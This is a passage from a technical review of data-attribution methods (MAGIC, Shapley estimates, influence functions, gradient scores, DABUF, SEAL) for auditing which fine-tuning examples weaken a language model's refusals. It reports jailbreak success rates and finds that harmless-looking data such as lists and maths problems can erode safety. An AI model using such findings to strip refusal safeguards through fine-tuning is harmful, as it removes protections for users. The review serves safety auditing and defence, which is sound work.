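Ilyas and Engstrom's own method, MAGIC, approximates much less. They give each example a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss during training, so that 1 is normal training and 0 is removal. The final utility is then a function of all n weights, and MAGIC calculates its exact derivative with respect to each one. It starts at the end of training, with the effect of the final model weights on the utility, and works backwards through every update. At each step it calculates how much the examples in that batch affected the outcome, and it adds up these contributions over the whole run. The prediction for removing a set R is

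v(D \ R) ≈ v(D) − Σ ∂v/∂wᵢ,

where the sum runs over the examples in R.

Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA on about 300,000 instructions and used MAGIC to predict the loss on 32 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97 when they dropped 1% of the data. Chen and colleagues later fine-tuned a GPT-2-style model on 2,048 short passages from children's stories and measured an LDS of 0.995 with 1% of the data removed and 0.996 with 5%. The corresponding scores for an image network trained from scratch were 0.91 and 0.78. Fine-tuning may be closer to linear than training from scratch, though the two set-ups also differed in architecture, data and optimiser.

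MAGIC takes about three to five times the compute of one training run for each measured output. The average log-probability of refusal over hundreds of harmful prompts is a single output, so one backward pass gives its derivative for every training example. With the 15-minute runs assumed above, values for all 10,000 examples would take about an hour, compared with 15,000 GPU-hours for the regression. A separate set of values for each of 500 prompts would need 500 passes. Chen and colleagues tried to recover 500 such sets from fewer passes by measuring well-chosen combinations of outputs. In the GPT-2 experiment, the method with the highest LDS reached 0.39 with 50 passes and 0.55 with 100. Another of their methods recovered the values with less total error but had a lower LDS, partly because total error gives more weight to outputs with large values.

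These savings require a utility with a useful derivative, such as a log-probability or a margin, rather than a judge's verdict of "harmful" or "not harmful". The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard procedures are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to adjust the optimiser for Gemma-2B. Their tests also kept the seed fixed between the original run and the retraining, so the LDS of 0.97 does not apply when a developer retrains with a new seed. Averaging the derivatives from several seeds would address this, but the compute required would grow in proportion to the number of seeds.

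Unlike a datamodel fitted at 50% inclusion, MAGIC's values describe the effects of small changes to the full dataset. MAGIC's accuracy declined as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. Like leave-one-out effects, its values are better suited to small deletions than to choosing a small subset.

### Smaller models as stand-ins

Another way to save compute is to estimate the values on a small model and apply them to a large one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether changes in training data affect small and large models similarly. They trained language models of several sizes on ten data mixtures and compared their losses on six test sets. Ranking the mixtures by loss generally gave much the same order for models with 57 million parameters as for models with 760 million, and the smaller models took 1/175 of the training compute.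 This held even on some tasks where the small models answered no better than chance. For models with 40 million parameters, the agreement remained high on four test sets but was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of factual questions.

Agreement between small and large models on whole data mixtures does not guarantee agreement on single examples. Khaddaj and colleagues tested single examples on image networks, using TRAK to estimate their values. For the largest ImageNet network, values from networks 1,000 times smaller had an LDS of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for values from the network itself. The difference was small, but both scores were low. When they used language-model datamodels to select pretraining data, the benefit started to decline once the small model used a quarter of the large one's compute, a much tighter limit than the factor of 175 for mixtures.

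For refusal, the stand-in would have to be a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, which rules out the smallest models in these experiments. Using a chat model with one billion parameters instead of eight billion could reduce the 15,000 GPU-hours to perhaps 2,000. But the two models may have had different safety training, and an example that weakens refusal in one could leave the other unaffected. Khaddaj and colleagues measured pretraining losses and image classification, so we can't tell from their results whether a smaller model would be a reliable stand-in for refusal.

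### Has anyone fitted a datamodel to refusal?

No one appears to have published a datamodel of refusal or jailbreak outcomes, meaning a regression that predicts them from which examples were in the fine-tuning set. The closest work is *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which uses a linear regression to predict the log-probability of refusal from 75 features of the model's internal activations on a prompt. The regression therefore predicts which prompts a given model will refuse. On new prompts it was right 64% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset. The study then estimates the influence of each of 200 fine-tuning examples, half of them refusal demonstrations, from a single simulated training step, without retraining on random subsets.

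*Concept Influence* (2026) does retrain, but on selected data. It ranks the English conversations in OASST1, a public instruction dataset, by their estimated contribution to an "evil" trait, and fine-tunes Qwen2-7B on the safest ones. Training on all the data raised the trait score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and the instruction-following score from 38 to 67, and filtering gave a better tradeoff between the two. He and colleagues also fine-tuned on selected sets of 100 examples, with five seeds for each set. These experiments are not enough to fit a datamodel, because results from a few deliberately extreme sets cannot separate the effects of the individual examples within each set.

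A small datamodel of refusal would take little compute to build. Since 100 harmless examples can be enough to change refusal substantially, a study could start with a pool of 200 and draw subsets of varying sizes. Seven runs per example would mean 1,400 runs, or fewer than 50 GPU-hours at two minutes each. Researchers could reuse the measured utilities to calculate an LDS for gradient scores and hidden-state comparisons on the same pool, without training more models.

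## Can Shapley values be estimated without thousands of fine-tuning runs?

The Shapley formula uses the utility of every subset of the data, and a dataset of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets. Twenty examples would require about a million fine-tuning runs, and for 10,000 examples the number of runs has 3,011 digits. *Local Shapley* (Yang and Chen, 2026) notes that exact computation is #P-hard, which places it among counting problems with no known efficient algorithm. In practice, researchers estimate the values, and most of their shortcuts replace fine-tuning with something else.

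### Sampling random orders

The usual estimate of an example's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over a random sample of orders. For each order, a developer fine-tunes the chat model on the first example and tests it, then starts again from the original chat model with the first two examples, then the first three, and so on. Each change in utility is one marginal contribution of the example just added. One order of n examples therefore takes n runs and gives one measurement per example.

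Estimating Shapley values from 100 orders of 10,000 examples takes a million runs, one per example in each order. The training sets contain 5,000 examples on average, so the 15 minutes per run assumed for datamodels applies here too. The total is 250,000 GPU-hours, or about three and a half years on a machine with eight GPUs, compared with 15,000 GPU-hours for the datamodel. Larger datasets need even more compute. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) puts one training run on 160,800 preference pairs at 26 GPU-hours. It allows 100 such runs for Data Shapley and calls the resulting 2,600 GPU-hours a lower bound. That bound is very low, since a single order of that dataset would take 160,800 runs and roughly two million GPU-hours.

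Even a million runs may not give useful precision. Suppose that fine-tuning on all 10,000 examples lowers refusal by 50 points, so the average example is worth −0.005 points. If an example's measured contribution varies by about one point from order to order, the average over 100 orders (a million runs) has a standard error of 0.1 points, 20 times the size of the average value. Reducing the error to 0.005 points would take 40,000 orders.

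Storing results helps only when there are few things to value. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) samples 64 orders of whole data sources and stores the result for each subset so that it doesn't have to be computed again. Ten sources have only 1,024 subsets, so the same ones soon come up again. But two random orders of 10,000 examples will almost never share a subset, apart from the empty and full ones.

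Ghorbani and Zou proposed another way to save compute, called truncation. They stop going through an order once the utility is within a chosen tolerance of the full dataset's utility, and they record a contribution of zero for the remaining examples. This could save a lot of compute for refusal. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with full fine-tuning, 100 Alpaca examples were enough to make the model answer most harmful requests. If thousands more changed the refusal rate little, each order would stop after about 100 runs, and 100 orders would take 10,000 runs instead of a million. But each example would be among the first 100 in only one order on average, and about 37% of examples would never be measured.

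Truncation also assumes that the remaining examples have little effect once the utility is near its final level. In the three-example dataset used earlier, the refusal rate is 90% before any examples are added and 85% after all three are. With a tolerance of five points, truncation would stop before adding any examples and give each one a value of zero, even though B alone lowers the refusal rate by ten points.

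For some models, one can do fewer runs without this loss. Yang and Chen study models in which only certain training examples can affect a given prediction, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees. They train once on each relevant subset and reuse the result. Fine-tuning a language model changes weights that all its answers share, so no similar set of examples is safe to ignore.

### Replacing fine-tuning with a simpler model

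In *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Large Language Models Using Transferred Shapley Values*, Schoch, Mishra and Ji (2023) keep the sampling but replace the language model with a linear classifier, a method they call TS-DShapley. They run each example through the pretrained model once, take its hidden state just before the output layer, and compress this to 32 numbers. They then draw a random subset of the data, remove its examples one at a time in random order, and retrain the classifier after each removal. Each change in accuracy is the removed example's marginal contribution, which they average over many subsets.

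To test the ranking, they removed the lowest-valued examples and fine-tuned two small language models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, on the rest. Accuracy rose in all six combinations of model and task. The largest gains were on RTE, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. RoBERTa's accuracy on RTE rose from 78.8% to 80.1%, and DistilBERT's rose from 61.8% to 65.2%. Removing the same number of RTE examples at random lowered RoBERTa's accuracy to 68.4%.

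Schoch and colleagues didn't compare their values with those from fine-tuning, and good filtering doesn't show that the two match. On the largest dataset, their subsets contained at most 2% of the training data, so the method measured contributions only to small sets, while the Shapley value gives every set size equal weight. The values also depended on the model. When the researchers chose RoBERTa's RTE data using DistilBERT's hidden states, accuracy was 76.2%, lower than with no filtering.

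*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, still lists this approach among ways to reduce the computation Shapley values require, but it seems poorly suited to measuring effects on refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens refusal by changing weights inside the model, and TS-DShapley keeps those weights fixed. Its values measure how much an example helps a classifier sort texts into categories, not how much it contributes to refusal after fine-tuning.

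Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, imitate fine-tuning more closely with a method called FreeShap. Like TRAK, FreeShap starts from each example's gradient. The dot product of two examples' gradients measures how much training on one would affect the other, and a matrix K holds these products for all pairs. The prediction for a test input x after training on a set S is then

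f(x) = K(x, S) K(S, S)⁻¹ Y(S),

where Y(S) contains the correct labels for S. This formula, known as kernel regression, approximates fine-tuning as long as the weights move so little that the gradients hardly change. The matrix for any subset is a part of the matrix for the full dataset, so the gradients need calculating only once. After that, every fine-tuning run in the sampled orders becomes a matrix calculation.

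FreeShap is one of the few shortcuts that researchers have compared with actual retraining. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on subsets of 500 examples and estimated Shapley values from sampled orders. They compared 50 of these values with FreeShap's and found rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 on four classification tasks. Training for only a single pass through the data, an older way to save compute, gave correlations between 0.32 and 0.58. The retrained values contain sampling error, so FreeShap's correlation with the true values could be higher.

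They also tested whether an example's value keeps the same sign when the data around it changes. They placed each of 50 examples in five different random datasets from the same task. The table shows the share of examples that got at least one value whose sign disagreed with the majority, for datasets of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. The Shapley values come from FreeShap.

| Task | Leave-one-out: 500 / 1,000 / 2,000 | Shapley: 500 / 1,000 / 2,000 |
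|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 86% / 38% / 90% | 30% / 50% / 46% |
| MR (film reviews) | 98% / 100% / 100% | 18% / 28% / 44% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 96% / 92% / 90% | 28% / 36% / 48% |
| RTE (inference) | 86% / 98% / 78% | 56% / 54% / 66% |

If each sign were a coin toss, about 94% of examples would have at least one disagreement, so most leave-one-out signs were close to random. The Shapley signs were more consistent in 11 of the 12 comparisons. But at 2,000 examples, between 44% and 66% of them still changed at least once, and on every task the share was higher than at 500. When an auditor labels an example "safety-degrading" because its value is negative, that value may depend as much on the rest of the dataset as on the example.

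FreeShap estimates the same kind of quantity as retraining, but for classification accuracy. Tian and colleagues used it for the language models in their data selection experiments, which were also classification tasks. Wang and colleagues left text generation to future work. A dataset of 10,000 responses with 200 tokens each contains two million predictions, each a choice among tens of thousands of tokens, so FreeShap's matrix would be enormous. One could perhaps limit the utility to the margin between refusal and compliance words at the start of an answer, but the training responses would still need the large matrix. It is also unclear whether the gradients stay nearly constant while a model goes from refusing most harmful requests to answering them.

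### Dividing up a single training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* instead measures how much each example contributed to the particular model that one run produced. In-Run Data Shapley treats each training step as a small game among the examples in that step's batch. The utility of a subset of the batch is how much results on test data would improve if the model's current weights were updated using only that subset. An example's total value is the sum of its Shapley values over all the steps that used it.

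For refusal, the test loss would be −log p(refusal | harmful prompt), averaged over a set of harmful prompts. A single step changes the weights so little that a first-order approximation is usually adequate. An example's value at step t is then

ηₜ ∇ℓ(refusal) · ∇ℓ(i),

where ηₜ is the learning rate, ∇ℓ(refusal) is the gradient of the test loss, and ∇ℓ(i) is the gradient of the loss on example i. The value is positive when learning the example's response also makes refusal more likely.

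The second-order version subtracts

(ηₜ²/2) ∇ℓ(i)ᵀ H Σ ∇ℓ(j),

where the sum runs over the batch, including i, and H describes how the test loss curves. This term makes similar examples share credit. Suppose that two identical examples are in the same batch and the first-order value of each is 10 units. Because of the curvature, one of them alone would improve the test loss by 9 units and both together by 16. The second-order value is 8 for each, which divides the 16 correctly.

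The calculation can add little to training time. In one layer of a network, an example's gradient is the product of two short lists of numbers, the layer's inputs and its error signals. The dot product of two examples' gradients can be computed from these lists without storing the gradients themselves. When the method's developers trained GPT-2, a small language model, the first-order version took about as long as ordinary training and the second-order version about twice as long. At the speed assumed above, ordinary training on all 10,000 examples would take about 30 minutes, so the first-order version would also take about 30 minutes and the second-order version about an hour.

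The approximations predicted the result of a single step with relative errors below 10% and 4% respectively. But retraining without an example would also change all the later steps, because the model would reach them with different weights. In-Run Data Shapley leaves out this effect, whereas MAGIC includes it by differentiating through the whole run. In-Run Data Shapley's values also depend on the order of the training examples. If two identical refusal demonstrations fall in different batches, the first may get more credit because the model has more left to learn from it, whereas Shapley values computed by retraining would be the same for both.

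In the one test that involved retraining, the second-order method gave negative values to about 16% of the text in a general pretraining dataset. GPT-2 retrained without that text reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. This is good evidence that the values can improve pretraining data, but it doesn't concern refusal.

The formulas above assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights directly along the gradient. Most language models train with Adam, which rescales each weight's update using past gradients. In-Run Data Shapley uses SGD as a stand-in for Adam. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on this substitution. It estimated Shapley values by retraining the same model with each optimiser, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since values from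 retraining are unstable even with one optimiser.

Ding and colleagues derived a version of the formula for the Adam optimizer. Within a single run, its values had a correlation above 0.99 with the measured effects of one-step updates, compared with 0.84 for the SGD formula. With a faster approximation, GPT-2 trained at about 95% of normal speed. They then removed the lowest-valued 10% of 5,000 film-review examples and retrained DistilBERT with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Accuracy was 88.8%, compared with 87.0% after removing a random 10%.

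With a refusal loss as its utility, In-Run Data Shapley would produce real Shapley values, but for games defined on single training steps, so they would describe one model's training rather than the average effect of including an example. Their sum would approximate the change in the log-probability of refusal during that run, which is useful for auditing an existing model. The first-order version is identical to the idealised form of TracIn, an older gradient score, so it is no better at detecting interactions between examples. In both, an example's contribution to a step is the same whatever else is in the batch.

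### Combining separately trained models

Tamine and colleagues reduce the number of training runs by doing arithmetic on the models' outputs. Their method values whole data sources rather than individual examples. It applies to preference data, in which each prompt has a better and a worse response, and to training methods that raise the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

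They train one model on each source, always starting from the same base model. To estimate what a model trained on several sources would do, they take the base model's log-probability for a response and add the change that each source caused on its own:

log p(S) ≈ log p(base) + Σ [ log p(i) − log p(base) ].

The result is correct up to a constant shared by all responses to a prompt, so it can show which of several fixed responses the combined model would favour. With nine sources, this takes nine training runs instead of one for each of the 511 combinations, and the formula is used to calculate the utility of every combination.

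The formula is exact if training on each source always reaches the best possible solution. Tamine and colleagues tested it on sets of three, six and nine sources, using models from four families. The errors in predicted preferences were at most twice the differences between repeated training runs with different seeds. But the models they compared against had trained on one source after another, and developers who mix all their data together may get a different model.

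Their utility was a reward model's score for the response the combined model would choose. If the utility were instead the log-probability of a fixed refusal minus that of a fixed harmful answer, the formula would add up the sources' separate effects. Each source's Shapley value would then equal its effect when used alone, and two nearly identical sources would both get full credit. A utility that depends on which response ranks highest could still show some interaction between sources, but only because of how it converts log-probabilities into choices.

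Applying the method to single examples would mean training a separate model on each one, so 10,000 examples would take 10,000 runs, as many as permutation sampling needs for one ordering of the examples. The effects of models each trained to convergence on one example also seem unlikely to add up to the effect of training on all the examples together.

### Showing examples instead of training on them

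Language models can also learn temporarily from examples in a prompt, and Song and colleagues use this to value data without any training. For each record in a dataset, they find its neighbours, the 15 other records with the most similar prompts. They measure the log-probability that the model assigns to the record's response, first with no example in the prompt and then with each neighbour in turn. A record's score is the average increase in log-probability it produces across the records that have it as a neighbour.

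This is only the first-order part of a Shapley value, the contribution to the empty set. In the three-example dataset, it would be +4 for A and −10 each for B and C, while the Shapley values are +6.33 for A and −5.67 each for B and C. Song and colleagues therefore compared the approximation with in-context Shapley values that they estimated from 20 random orders of the 15 neighbours. The rank correlation was positive for all 200 records and averaged 0.66. Two halves of the reference estimate, with ten orders each, had a correlation of 0.73, so noise in the reference probably kept the score from being much higher. The approximation also took only 1/19 of the compute.

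Both sides of this comparison come from prompts, so the 0.66 doesn't show whether the scores predict the effects of fine-tuning. One reason to expect a difference is that an example in a prompt affects one answer without changing the weights, while the loss of refusal after harmless fine-tuning comes from changes to the weights. Another is that the method tests a record only on others with similar prompts, so it would score a unit conversion by its effect on other unit conversions, never by its effect on harmful requests.

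Song and colleagues then audited HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human choices between two responses. Scoring all 160,800 training pairs took 9.7 GPU-hours. They flagged the 8,500 most unusual pairs and gave each one to Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with the neighbour that contradicted it most. Gemini judged the flagged pair's label wrong in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for random pairs. Some of the errors were safety inversions, in which the human rater had preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. In a similar audit of the test data, one label favoured a response that suggested trying it out first to someone who had been drinking and wanted to drive.

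The score that found these errors measured how a record's neighbours affected the probability of its own label. When Song and colleagues selected records by the Shapley-related score, which measures a record's effect on others, the error rate was 19.2% among the lowest-scoring records and 18.0% among the highest-scoring, compared with 19.7% for a random sample in the same experiment. The Shapley-related score did find errors in HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with quality ratings, where 18 of 70 flagged cases were errors, compared with 4 of 70 unflagged ones.

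They also trained Qwen3.5-9B on HH-RLHF after correcting or deleting the confirmed errors. The share of test pairs on which the model favoured the labelled response rose from 68.45% to 68.96%. On the test labels that the audit had corrected, the gain was at most about three points. Each figure comes from one run, and neither is a refusal rate. The method looks useful for finding mislabelled safety data before training, but its scores are not Shapley values of refusal after fine-tuning.

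### Direct tests on refusal

No one appears to have published Shapley values for individual fine-tuning examples using refusal or harmfulness as the utility. The methods that *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes for scoring safety-degrading data instead use gradients, hidden states, or a data selector trained on safe responses.

*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which values categories of data. It studies how much each of ten categories of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) improves safety when developers include that category in safety training. The utility of a set of categories is the safety of the model after training on that set, so this is a true retraining game, but with ten members instead of thousands.

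Zhou and colleagues measured the utility of 300 of the 1,024 possible sets of data categories for Qwen2.5-7B, fitted a model to some of the results, and used it to predict the rest. This is in effect a datamodel of safety, with categories in place of examples. The rank correlation between predicted and measured utility was 0.89 when they fitted the model to 50 sets and 0.92 when they used 150. The fitted model can supply the utilities that the Shapley formula requires. The researchers checked Shapley values estimated this way against exact ones only on artificial utility functions, where they could calculate the utility of every subset.

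They also found that good individual values don't guarantee a good selection. On 90 artificial functions with 20 members each, the five members with the highest exact Shapley values achieved 67% of the possible improvement over a random set. Adding whichever member helped most at each step achieved 83%, and choosing the five that were best on their own achieved 47%. In a separate experiment, they put safety demonstrations in the prompt of Ministral-3-8B without training it. The four categories that worked best alone scored 0.54 together, hardly better than the 0.53 average for random sets, while choosing categories one at a time gave 0.94. First-order scores may have the same problem, because they also measure what each item does alone.

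Grouping examples makes it practical to compute exact Shapley values for refusal. A developer who divided 10,000 examples into ten groups by source or topic would need at most 1,024 runs, or 256 GPU-hours if each run took 15 minutes on one GPU. The developer could then identify which groups weakened refusal, but not which examples within them.

Valuing single examples would be feasible with a small pool. Using 100 orderings of 200 examples would take 20,000 runs, or about 670 GPU-hours at two minutes each. Precision would also be less of a problem, because the same 50-point fall divided among 200 examples averages 0.25 points each, more than twice the standard error of 0.1 assumed above. Researchers could then compare In-Run Data Shapley and the other shortcuts with Shapley values for refusal estimated by retraining.

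## How well do gradient scores find the examples that weaken refusal?

Most published experiments that score individual fine-tuning examples for safety use gradients or hidden states. A gradient score needs about one pass through the model per example and no retraining, so it can cover datasets far too large for Shapley values or datamodels. However, it estimates only how a small update on one example would change the probability of certain responses.

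### From one training step to a score

Let θ stand for the model's weights and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on an example z, which is −log p(response | prompt). One step of gradient descent on z moves the weights to

θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ),

where η is the learning rate. Now take a second example a, which pairs a harmful prompt with a harmful answer and isn't in the training data. If the step is small, the loss on a changes almost in proportion to the change in the weights. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

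ℓ(a; θ′) ≈ ℓ(a; θ) + ∇ℓ(a; θ) · (θ′ − θ).

Putting the first equation into the second gives

ℓ(a; θ) − ℓ(a; θ′) ≈ η ∇ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ℓ(a; θ).

The left side is the gain in the log-probability of the harmful answer after one step of training on z. The right side is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. An example with a high score is therefore risky, and its safety value has the opposite sign to its score. The known responses used for comparison, such as a, are called the anchor set.

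This score differs from a true retraining effect in three ways. It treats z as the first and only training example, although a real run takes many steps and the gradients change between them. It omits how removing z would change what the model learns from the other examples, which a leave-one-out effect includes. It is also based on the probability of specific prewritten answers, which may not track the refusal rate.

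### Influence functions, TracIn and LESS

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to machine learning in 2017, start from the finished model. Suppose that training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over n examples. Removing z shifts this minimum slightly, and the loss on a rises by about

(1/n) ∇ℓ(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the contribution of directions in which the training loss curves steeply. In those directions the rest of the data largely determines the weights, so one example makes little difference. The formula estimates the leave-one-out effect, including its tendency to undervalue duplicates.

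Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum, but developers usually stop fine-tuning language models after a few passes through the data, well before that point. They also require the Hessian, which would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it. Jiao and colleagues found one approximation, DataInf, markedly faster than another, EKFAC.

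TracIn, from 2020, drops the Hessian and follows the training run. It uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and adds up the one-step scores:

Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(a; θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z; θₜ).

An example can therefore get a low score from the original model and a higher one later, once refusal has started to weaken. The disadvantage is that computing the later score requires fine-tuning on the suspect data first. Like In-Run Data Shapley, TracIn ignores how each training step changes the ones after it.

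LESS, a 2024 method for selecting instruction data, changes TracIn in three ways. It replaces the training example's gradient with the update the Adam optimiser would make. It also compresses the gradients by random projection, as TRAK does, and divides each by its length, which turns the dot product into a cosine similarity. Pan and colleagues follow this method and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers, which typically changes a cosine near zero by about 0.01.

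Dividing out the gradients' lengths can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model had only two weights and the anchor's gradient was (1, 0). An example with gradient (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, while one with gradient (2, 0) has a dot product of 2 and a cosine of 1. For a single step of plain gradient descent, the dot product gives the right order. But He and colleagues found that scores based on raw gradients favoured short responses, so they normalised the gradients. A normalised score can rank examples, but it doesn't predict how far the harmful answer's probability will move.

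| Method | Score | What it drops from a retraining effect |
|---|---|---|
| One step | η ∇ℓ(a) · ∇ℓ(z) | All later training and all other examples |
| Influence function | (1/n) ∇ℓ(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z) | Large changes in the weights, and training that stops before a minimum |
| TracIn | Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(a) · ∇ℓ(z) | The effect of each step on later steps |
| LESS | Σ ηₜ cos(∇ℓ(a), Adam update on z) | The same as TracIn, and the size of each update |

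### Why harmful anchors need safe ones

Much of the later work builds on the experiment that He and colleagues published in 2024. They first removed openly harmful examples and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, so that only harmless-looking examples remained. For anchors they took ten harmful requests about illegal activities and paired each with a harmful answer and with a safe one. They averaged the gradients in each group, using only the first ten tokens of each response, because a model usually shows there whether it will comply. Their score for an example with gradient g(z) is

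g(z) · g(harmful) − g(z) · g(safe).

They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on different selections and tested each model on 520 harmful instructions.

| Fine-tuning data | ASR, Alpaca (%) | ASR, Dolly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 ranked riskiest by gradients | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| 100 ranked riskiest by hidden states | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| Whole dataset, with different training settings | 34.6 | 44.8 |

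For comparison, 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%. The gradient score clearly found examples that weaken refusal more than average on both datasets, but its result on Dolly was unstable, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points over five seeds. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or maths problems.

The safe anchors were essential. Without them, the Alpaca ranking failed, as described earlier, and the Dolly ranking was reversed. The 100 Dolly examples ranked riskiest gave an ASR of 4.9%, while the 100 ranked safest gave 47.9%. With the safe anchors, the riskiest 100 gave 53.3% and the safest 100 gave 17.5%.

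He et al. suspect that similarity to harmful answers also reflects factors unrelated to safety. One such factor may be what harmful and safe answers share, since both respond to the same prompts in fluent English. Suppose one training example has a similarity of 0.30 to the harmful anchors and 0.35 to the safe ones, while another has 0.10 and −0.05. The first ranks as riskier if we use only the harmful anchors. Subtracting the similarity to the safe anchors gives −0.05 for the first and +0.15 for the second, which reverses the order.

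Apart from the normalisation, the two-anchor score estimates how one training step changes log p(harmful answer) − log p(safe answer), averaged over the anchor prompts. Its negative is therefore a one-step safety value for a margin utility, similar to the margin between refusal and compliance words described earlier. The one-anchor score estimates only whether harmful answers become more probable. But a training step can raise the probability of both kinds of answer, and what the model writes depends on which is more probable.

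Guo and colleagues found that even the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples raised the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 52.7%. They conclude that conflict with safety gradients affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it. As they describe it, though, their ranking compared examples only with harmful responses. In the study by He and colleagues, the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 53.1% with the one-anchor ranking and 3.8% with the two-anchor ranking. The missing safe anchors could therefore explain part of Guo and colleagues' result, although the two studies used different models.

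Their ranking was still somewhat informative. In the original model and two versions with extra safety training, the lowest-ranked examples gave attack success rates of 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random ones. They also tried a gradient-based outlier method by Guan and colleagues. Its lowest-ranked examples did less damage than random ones in two of the three models and more in the third (70.6% against 63.4%), though with only two seeds, that reversal may be noise.

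### Recovering planted harmful examples

Harmful examples slipped into a dataset should be easier to find than harmless-looking ones. Pan and colleagues' method, DABUF, scores each training example by its cosine similarity to unsafe anchors. They first used a compromised model's own harmful outputs as anchors, but this worked poorly for long answers, in which most words are innocuous and their gradients outweigh those of the harmful words. They instead used a moderation classifier, Llama Guard 3, to pick out fewer than 200 suspicious examples from the training data. People then checked these, and the confirmed ones became the anchors.

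The table shows results for Llama-3-8B with planted examples from ToxicChat and XSTest-Response. WildGuard is another moderation classifier. Each ASR comes from a model retrained without the 100 examples that a method ranked most suspicious.

| Method | ToxicChat: AUPRC | ToxicChat: ASR (%) | XSTest: AUPRC | XSTest: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 93.3 | – | 50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.303 | 90.0 | 0.825 | 50 |
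| WildGuard | 0.445 | 90.0 | 0.859 | 15 |
| DABUF | 0.520 | 86.7 | 0.741 | 5 |

The gradient score was better at finding the ToxicChat examples, while WildGuard was better at finding those from XSTest, which are more explicitly harmful. DABUF had the lowest ASR in both cases. But the test sets contained only 30 prompts for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest, so the ToxicChat difference between 90.0% and 86.7% comes from a single answer.

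In the XSTest comparison, DABUF and Llama Guard each removed 57 planted examples and 43 others, but the model retrained after DABUF's removals gave harmful answers to 1 of the 20 prompts, compared with 10 after Llama Guard's. As with the gap between LESS and representation similarity described earlier, DABUF may have found the examples that mattered most, or the two training runs may have differed by chance. In data without refusal demonstrations, Jiao and colleagues likewise found that removing 30 examples chosen by LESS improved safety more than removing 30 chosen by WildGuard.

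DABUF had an advantage that an ordinary audit might lack, because all the planted examples in each test came from one source and the anchors came from the same batch. The method only had to find examples similar to the anchors. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that real unsafe data is likely to be more varied.

### Learning the ranking

A gradient score looks at examples one at a time and never checks whether the selected set trains a safer model. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, make that the objective. They give each fine-tuning example a weight and look for the weights that minimise

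Σ ℓ(safe example; θ*),

where θ* is the model that results from training on the weighted data. Solving this exactly would require a full training run for every change of weights. Their algorithm adjusts the model and the weights together. It trains one copy of the model on both the safe examples and the weighted data, and a second copy on the weighted data alone. If the first copy fits an example worse than the second does, the example seems to conflict with the safe data, and the algorithm lowers its weight. The resulting weights are good for ranking, but they don't estimate any example's marginal contribution.

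In their experiments, Shen and colleagues saved memory by using a version without the second copy. This version treats any remaining loss as a sign of conflict, on the assumption that a large enough model could fit every example almost perfectly. Difficult but harmless examples might therefore lose weight too.

SEAL's main dataset combined 90,000 ordinary instructions from SlimOrca with 22,000 potentially unsafe conversations. SEAL kept the top 80%, and GPT-4 compared answers from a model fine-tuned on that subset with answers from a model trained on the full dataset. On harmful prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 69.3% of the comparisons after SEAL's selection and 56.3% after random selection. These win rates don't measure how many answers were harmful.

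The design may have made the task too easy. The "safe" examples were more SlimOrca data, and SlimOrca made up almost exactly 80% of the mixture, the same share that was kept. A ranker that only learned to recognise SlimOrca would therefore have done very well. When Shen and colleagues used harmless data throughout and removed 10%, the win rate on harmful prompts was 52.6% with SEAL and 53.5% with random removal.

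Random selection was also competitive when much less data was kept. With 20% of the mixture, another model, Merlinite-7B, improved on safety by 15.2 points after random selection and by 14.2 or 14.5 after SEAL, depending on which smaller model had learned the ranking. With 80%, it improved by 5.0 points after random selection and by 15.7 or 19.1 after SEAL. Learning the ranking took 14 to 20 hours on four GPUs, about as long as the 16 hours of ordinary fine-tuning, though a developer could reuse the ranking.

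*Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to the examples that strengthen refusal. It looks for the refusal demonstrations that leave a model most resistant to later harmful fine-tuning. For each batch, the algorithm simulates one training step on the weighted demonstrations and then one step on harmful data. It raises the weights of demonstrations that keep the loss on separate safety examples low after the harmful step.

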